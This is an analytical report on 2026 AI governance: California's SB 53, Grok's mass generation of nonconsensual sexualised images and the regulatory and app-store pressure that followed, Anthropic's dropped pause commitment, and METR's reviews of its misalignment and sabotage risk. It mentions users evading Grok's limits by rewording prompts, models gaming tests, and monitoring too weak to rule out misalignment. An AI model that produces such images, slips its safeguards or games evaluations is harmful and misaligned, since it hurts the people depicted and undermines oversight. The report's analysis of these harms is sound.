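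The report's contributors know the law well, and several have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services. They explain persuasively why a legislature might start with disclosure, but they are less reassuring about how the state would check what companies disclose. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents, and without those two things the state mostly has to trust the companies.

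Outside audits would help check whether companies follow their own safety policies. California wants to make them mandatory, but legislators are still learning what AI evaluators do and what can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will have little to report if the framework is vague. Audits work better when someone other than the company has set a minimum standard.

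The EU code of practice may already discourage OpenAI from weakening its safety framework. OpenAI wrote its May framework to satisfy both the code and California's law, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The framework's headings use the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four risk categories match the four that the code singles out. The code also tells companies to define risk tiers. So the promise at issue in the September complaint probably exists because of the EU, and OpenAI can't easily drop it to avoid trouble in California without falling short of the code it signed. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, has more freedom to keep its framework loose.

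### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override all of the state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The state laws remain in force, and a Senate draft that would have overridden them stalled in September 2026.

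AI companies would rather have one set of rules. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for "harmonized legal frameworks" and argued that company policies and isolated regulations were not enough. Altman called for federal regulation again on 14 September, the day the second Midas complaint became public. The companies have a fair case, since dealing with different deadlines and offices in three states creates work that doesn't make anyone safer.

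A federal law could also be stronger than SB 53, as the Senate draft would have been with its duty of care, or it could copy SB 53's reliance on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Enforcement would suffer most if the law removed the states' powers without replacing them. Large developers could then treat their frameworks as voluntary again in the United States, and California's attorney general would have to rely on whatever older laws Congress had left him.

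## Grok's sexualised images, January 2026: regulators, national blocks and app stores

Around the time SB 53 took effect, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered image publicly. Most of the targets were women and girls, and some were children. SB 53 did not protect them because it deals with catastrophic risks. The pressure on xAI came from governments using other powers and from Apple, which could remove the Grok app from its store.

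xAI's own rules forbade this use. The company told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits" using its tools "to undress real people", according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. But xAI also advertised a "spicy mode". A lawsuit that Virginia filed in November alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent", and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a child (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

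### How many images

Because Grok posted its replies publicly, outsiders could count them. Bouchaud, a researcher at the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 53% of them showed people in minimal clothing. On 5 and 6 January the researcher Genevieve Oh tracked Grok's posts for 24 hours. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

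Two later studies estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

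CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children in its sample, and from these it estimated a total of about 23,000. If the sample was random, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. CCDH did not check the prompts or the original photographs, so its estimate of three million sexualised images may also include images of people who had consented or who do not exist.

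None of these estimates covers what people made privately on Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from there, and they were far more graphic than the images on X. Almost a tenth of them showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity.

### What came before each change

| January 2026 | Pressure | What xAI or X did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors; Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X to explain | Announces no general limit |
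| 9 January | Britain's prime minister says a ban is possible; Japan formally asks for improvements | Limits image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Keeps the limit to subscribers |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Says Grok on X will no longer put real people in revealing clothes, for any user |
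| 15–21 January | The Philippines announces a block and imposes it | Promises to remove specific tools, after which the block ends |
| During January | Apple rejects an update to the Grok app and threatens to remove it | Submits further changes, which Apple approves |

The limit to subscribers began on 9 January, the day before Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, although Rankin describes it as a response to the national bans and investigations. Pressure from Britain is a more likely cause, since Ofcom (2026) had contacted X on 5 January. The limit was also a very small concession, because people who did not pay could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's website and app. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that charging for the images "simply made that generation profitable".

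The change on 14 January went further, and it is harder to tell what caused it. By then two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. British ministers had also promised to bring into force a law against creating intimate images without consent, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. The design of the change suggests the law mattered more than public opinion. xAI used geo-blocking, which applies a limit only in certain places, and said its principle was that Grok obeyed the laws of each country or state.

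The new limits did not cover Grok's website or app. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning. The New York Times found that Grok on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had also left many existing images up. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

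The Philippines is the clearest case of a government winning a concession with a block. It blocked Grok on 16 January, after xAI had announced its general limits, and lifted the block five days later when xAI promised to remove specific tools. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and Indonesia's 22. None of the three governments had to prove anything in court first. Japan, by contrast, has an AI law with no penalties. It made a formal request on 9 January, and a week later its minister said X had not replied.

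But a block also gives a government a reason to settle quickly, because its own citizens lose access to the service. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, too soon to know whether xAI's changes would last. A larger country that blocks an American company may also face retaliation. When Britain said it might ban X, a US congresswoman called for sanctions against Britain.

### Apple's private threat

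Apple could act against Grok without a new law or a court order. Apps in its App Store must follow its guidelines, and Apple reviews each new version before iPhone users can install it. If Apple had removed Grok, new users could not have downloaded the app and existing users would have stopped getting updates, though the website would still have worked. Google has similar power over its own store.

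Payment companies can also cut off a business by refusing to process its customers' payments. They gained more leverage over xAI when the images on X were limited to subscribers, because the images became part of a paid service. Losing a single supplier can be enough to close a website. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images of real people), shut down in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" stopped working with it.

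Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). They also argued that doing nothing would undercut Apple's case for controlling its store (MacRumors, *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026)). This gave Apple a commercial reason to act, because Apple defends that control partly by saying it keeps users safe. On 15 January a coalition called Get Grok Gone made the same demand of both companies.

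Neither company publicly threatened to remove the apps. But in April, NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent to the senators on 30 January. According to The Next Web, Apple had found that both apps broke its guidelines and demanded a content moderation plan. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then decided that X had substantially fixed its violations but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later version.

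Apple did better at enforcement than most of the governments because it examined each attempted fix before accepting it and could have carried out its threat the same day. But Apple required only substantial improvement, and NBC News found that people could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests.

Apple's threat was also less useful because Apple kept it private. Other developers could not learn from it, and the people in the images could not know what Apple had demanded or object when it approved the app. Google had not published a reply to the senators by April, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, so it is unclear whether Google did anything. No payment company seems to have publicly threatened to stop serving xAI.

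The Next Web attributes xAI's confusing series of changes that month to Apple's demands. The demands may explain some of the changes, but the accounts of the letter do not date each rejection, so Apple's threat could have come before or after the 14 January announcement. The geo-blocking looks more like a response to governments, because Apple's guidelines did not depend on whether an image was legal in a particular country.

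### Why xAI gave way, and on what

Criticism alone seems to have had little effect. xAI answered journalists' questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk joked about a picture of a toaster in a bikini. After he shared an image of himself in a bikini, Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, the outrage was one of the company's gains from the breach. Normative power works on companies that want to look responsible, but xAI had advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other chatbots refused.

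Losing access to users would hurt xAI regardless of what it thought of its critics. A national block or app-store removal also takes effect immediately, unlike most fines, and xAI could avoid either with little loss by restricting one feature. The people in the photographs were dependent stakeholders, and they made progress when governments and Apple took up their claim.

xAI gave up the public images on X first, where anyone could see and count them. It took longer to restrict what people made in private on its website and app. Free users could generate images there until March, when xAI limited the feature to subscribers. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit deepfakes. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)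 cited a Reuters investigation which found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who misused its tool and says it acted promptly to tighten protections. No company can block every clever prompt. But a user who tells the chatbot that the subject has not consented isn't using a clever prompt, and Virginia argues that most other major developers had built safeguards against such images from the start.

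### Fines, orders and lawsuits by December 2026

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had violated privacy law. In October Ofcom said it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Its investigation concerns X, and Ofcom has acknowledged that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Like SB 53, the Act relies heavily on companies to assess their own risks.

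The Commission has fined X €120 million, but for earlier breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches, and links to a report that the Commission had imposed a protective measure on X over Grok.

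An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it has not yet enforced the ones it had. But the ban lets a regulator act against the tool itself without first showing that a platform assessed its risks badly.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits the companies made from the violations, and an order against further ones. As in New Mexico's case against Facebook, the total penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. Both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations.

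Virginia's case also relies on X's January announcement that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that this statement to consumers was false or misleading because people could still make such images on Grok's app and website. If Virginia wins, the announcement X made to relieve the pressure will have given states a new ground for suing it.

People in the images have also brought cases. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee followed in March, and Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, did so in June. They can point to a particular image and the harm it did them, so they can establish standing much more easily than campaigners who sue over a danger to everyone.

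### The framework that xAI published late

xAI had broken a very different safety promise the year before. At Seoul it had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published only a draft that month and said a final version would follow within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May without one, as the Midas Project pointed out. xAI published the final framework in August, more than three months late.

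Anyone could detect this breach by looking at xAI's website, but no country blocked Grok over it. Apple's guidelines cover what an app shows its users, not whether its developer has published a risk policy. No identifiable person had been hurt, so nobody could sue for damages or tell a reporter how the delay had harmed them. SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework.

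## Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause: what directors, trustees and investors could do

xAI published its safety framework late. Anthropic had published the industry's first in September 2023, with a promise to stop developing and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. On 24 February 2026, in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, Anthropic withdrew that promise. It published the new policy along with its reasons, so critics could not accuse it of a silent deletion. They could only argue that it should have kept its word.

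### What Anthropic promised and what it kept

The framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would need. Anthropic's current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters that block dangerous requests and extra protection for the model's weights. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm until its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

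Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote to the second version, of October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to regulate. From then on the promise to pause depended on what rivals did, and an ordinary competitor moving quickly could trigger the exception.

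Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, is a complete rewrite.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards already in use | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | Required at a higher level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
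| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold dropped in favour of a much higher one |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future levels | A public "roadmap" of non-binding goals |
| Overall assessment of risk | None required | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Anthropic gave up promises about safeguards it would need later, for more dangerous models, without lowering any safeguard it already had.

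Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that kind of argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

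The word "every" makes the second condition hard to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of being demonstrably safe. The chance that all five are safe is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So even if most companies behaved well, Anthropic would usually be free to go ahead. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough.

### The argument from collective action

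Anthropic's case for the change has four steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, not just one of them.
2. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
4. So a pause by one company could leave the world less safe than no pause at all.

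Anthropic concluded that it should commit only to what it can do regardless of what its rivals do, and recommend the rest to the industry. It wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Few people would dispute the first step. The second and third depend on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for six weeks to finish its security work would still have its researchers, its computers and a model close to the best, but it might not if it stopped for two years. The second step also assumes that rivals and governments would not react, but Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted action on the collective problem.

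Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described, in which a rival forces it to choose between pausing and falling behind, "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule in advance is more honest than changing it in the middle of a release, but it means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the old rule.

The four steps also don't explain why Anthropic had to remove the promise, because the 2024 exception already let it keep going if a reckless rival was ahead. A better reason is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Now that a declaration has smaller consequences, Anthropic might report the danger more candidly. Outsiders can partly check whether it does, because it now has to publish its reasoning.

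### Objections, and a change of mind at GovAI

A promise to pause matters only when a company has a valuable model, inadequate safeguards and competitors close behind. Anthropic now says it might go ahead in that situation. Breaking the old promise would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from a regulator. Under the new policy, Anthropic can state in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction.

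Many people had also thought the promise was binding. Anthropic let them think so by advertising the commitment and leaving the exception in a footnote. Some of them now trust its other commitments less. By the time a promise turns out to be conditional, it may already have attracted employees, customers and favourable coverage. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research similarly helped it keep staff.

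Other companies could cite Anthropic's example to drop a promise without also adopting its new reports. Eleven had similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. It isn't clear that any has done so. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 added risk tiers that outsiders could check, probably because of the EU's code of practice.

Williams and Freund, whose posts for GovAI give their own views, called their first reaction "rather negative" but later became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, and by its own reasoning lose its influence. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought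 a pause likely.

Their preference is reasonable if the promise was already close to worthless. But they don't mention an advantage of the second option. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to show publicly that a particular rival had crossed a particular line, while people were paying attention. It no longer has to do that. Williams and Freund do think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on rivals or committing to a pause, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

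### Who could have stopped the change

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes these governance measures as similar to the earlier ones, so the February rewrite presumably went through the same process. A majority of directors could have refused it, but the trustees had only a right to be consulted.

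No law required Anthropic to keep the promise either, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic has also written a separate document to meet its legal duties and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it may be able to violate the policy without violating SB 53, as long as it doesn't mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

Employees could object. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms, like those in OpenAI's exit agreements, to stop them from raising safety concerns. They also have an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but a properly approved change isn't a breach. To block the change, staff would have had to threaten to leave together, and there is no sign that they did.

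### What the trustees control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has explained that this form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to add that accountability. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation.

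The trust was designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither investors nor the public can vote them out. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, would become a trustee, it described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

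The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held the seven seats in October 2026. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three unless the trustees filled the vacant seat.

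Even with all four seats filled, the trustees could act only indirectly. If the directors they elected approved a change the trustees disliked, the trustees could replace them and ask the new directors to reverse it. This gives the trustees real power over a policy the company revises every year or so, but much less over a model it plans to release next week. No trustee seems to have objected publicly to dropping the pause.

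The trustees can also lose their powers. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation requires the trust's consent before anyone converts its special share into an ordinary one, according to loops, but Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. Outsiders can't easily establish how large that majority must be, because the trust agreement isn't public. The agreement also lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. It gives no such right to humanity, which the trust is meant to benefit. OpenAI is controlled by a charity that an attorney general supervises, but the trust doesn't control Anthropic through such a nonprofit.

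Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes the balance of power again. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust will still elect most of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees will get a separate class of shares that can vote on a few questions. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough of the founders have left.

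Version 3.0 gives the trustees one direct veto. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable. Anthropic used the same argument to justify dropping the pause, so the trustees could be asked to decide the hardest case the policy leaves open. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. But management writes the report, and can avoid the trustees' vote by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms.

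### What investors have asked for

Investors do not seem to have publicly pressed Anthropic to keep the promise or to drop it, and they kept investing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, compares the company's valuation with its scores from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks. Within a week of the October 2024 revision to Anthropic's framework, SaferAI cut its score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", because Anthropic had replaced measurable limits with looser language. SaferAI cut the score to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, the month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

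By June the valuation was $965 billion, according to Nolan (2026). In April Google had committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on Anthropic reaching certain milestones. Withdrawing the promise didn't stop Anthropic from raising money. The higher valuation isn't evidence that investors wanted the promise withdrawn, though, because fast-growing sales explain most of a rise like that. If Google's milestones are commercial, a long pause could cost Anthropic part of the $30 billion.

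Analysts have considered how Anthropic's safety structure could affect what investors will pay for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could make some investors discount the shares. PitchBook (2026) gave the company's governance 8.0 in a scorecard for the share sale, and listed whether the trust would "retain its status" among the unknowns that could change the score.

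Lenders often have more control than small shareholders, because a loan agreement can forbid a borrower to do certain things. There is no public sign that a lender has used one to demand safety from Anthropic. The company hardly needs ordinary loans yet, because it has about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. Part of Amazon's investment is in convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares, and a lender who expects to become a shareholder mostly wants the shares to rise. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. If it ever has to borrow for that, lenders will have more say, but their first concern will be repayment, which a pause would endanger.

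Ordinary buyers of the new shares will have little power. Only one of the five classes of stock is for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Even if every other shareholder voted for a resolution to restore the pause, the founders could defeat it with their 50.1%.

Listing the shares would make it much easier to sue, though. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares, which is about $19 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, which a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could afford. They would probably still lose a case about the pause, since Delaware courts defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest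 and made a decision a sensible person could have made. Anthropic's published argument would help the directors show all this.

### When a false safety statement breaks securities law

The registration statement also increases Anthropic's legal risk if it exaggerates its safety. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, people who buy the shares can sue over their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule for statements made elsewhere also covers private companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case without showing that any investor lost money.

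In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after fatal crashes.

A specific claim about the present would carry the most legal risk for Anthropic. If it told investors that its ASL-3 safeguards covered a model and they didn't, that would be a false statement of fact, and investors might well care, because an accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Most courts would find a statement that it is "committed to safety" too vague to support a claim. The risk from a promise to pause in future falls between the two. Openly changing its mind in February did not make Anthropic's earlier promise a false statement, and the same is true under consumer protection law.

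Securities law compensates people who paid too much for their shares, so an investor whose shares more than doubled in value after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause has nothing to claim. Shareholders would probably sue only after a disaster lowered the share price.

The law also gives companies more reason to disclose risks than to reduce them, because investors can't easily complain about a risk they were told of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as also telling investors that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. If that reading is right, Anthropic has little to fear from a shareholder who later complains that it didn't slow down alone.

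### What METR could achieve without power

Without the promise to pause, Anthropic relies more on publishing its reasoning and letting outsiders criticise it. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if both Anthropic concludes that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public Risk Report leaves out information a reader would need to judge the danger. In practice, Anthropic has gone further than this by letting METR, the independent evaluator, review several of its reports in 2026, though METR had no power to block a model.

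The earlier reviews led to corrections in the text of Anthropic's reports. After METR examined a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR (2026) expected the public text to be updated to match. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was low but found the evidence for it inadequate, and again expected a revision.

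Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, assessed the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

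Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed none of its conclusions. So a reviewer with no power, working only from the company's own internal report, could still publish a damaging judgement. But the judgement should also worry anyone who hoped the reports would replace the pause. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve. A company with a promise to pause would then have had to show that its safeguards were good enough.

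Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced better access for METR. According to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic did keep a right to redact confidential information.

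Anthropic used that right heavily in the first assessment under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could give its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of what it found. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe which findings depended on the removed evidence.

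Evaluators with better access would still have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company can train a model to do well on the available tests without making it safer.

On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as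 a year earlier, although Amodei had been calling for a slowdown.

METR had publicized an embarrassing comparison, which few of the people with formal power over Anthropic had tried to do. But METR could not make the company slow down or declare the threshold crossed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic itself decides when a model reaches the level that requires an outside review.

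## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer presses a company to give up its limits

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop two other safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Most people who press AI companies about their promises want them kept, but Hegseth represented a customer that wanted these two dropped and could do much more to a supplier than stop buying from it.

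### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her ruling on the dispute that followed, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

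Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

Both limits existed only as written policy. The firms that supplied Claude to the department agreed to the policy, but Anthropic could not see what the department typed into the model, so it would have had trouble learning of a breach. It also could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. Anthropic's only known query about a military operation went through a contractor, the software company Palantir. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record described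 Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. That is an engineering judgement, and better models might change it. It objected to mass surveillance partly because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", a problem that better models would make worse.

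### The case for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

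The department's best argument is that limits in a supplier's contract are undemocratic because they give the supplier a say over lawful military operations. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. Nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic's next chief executive might set different limits.

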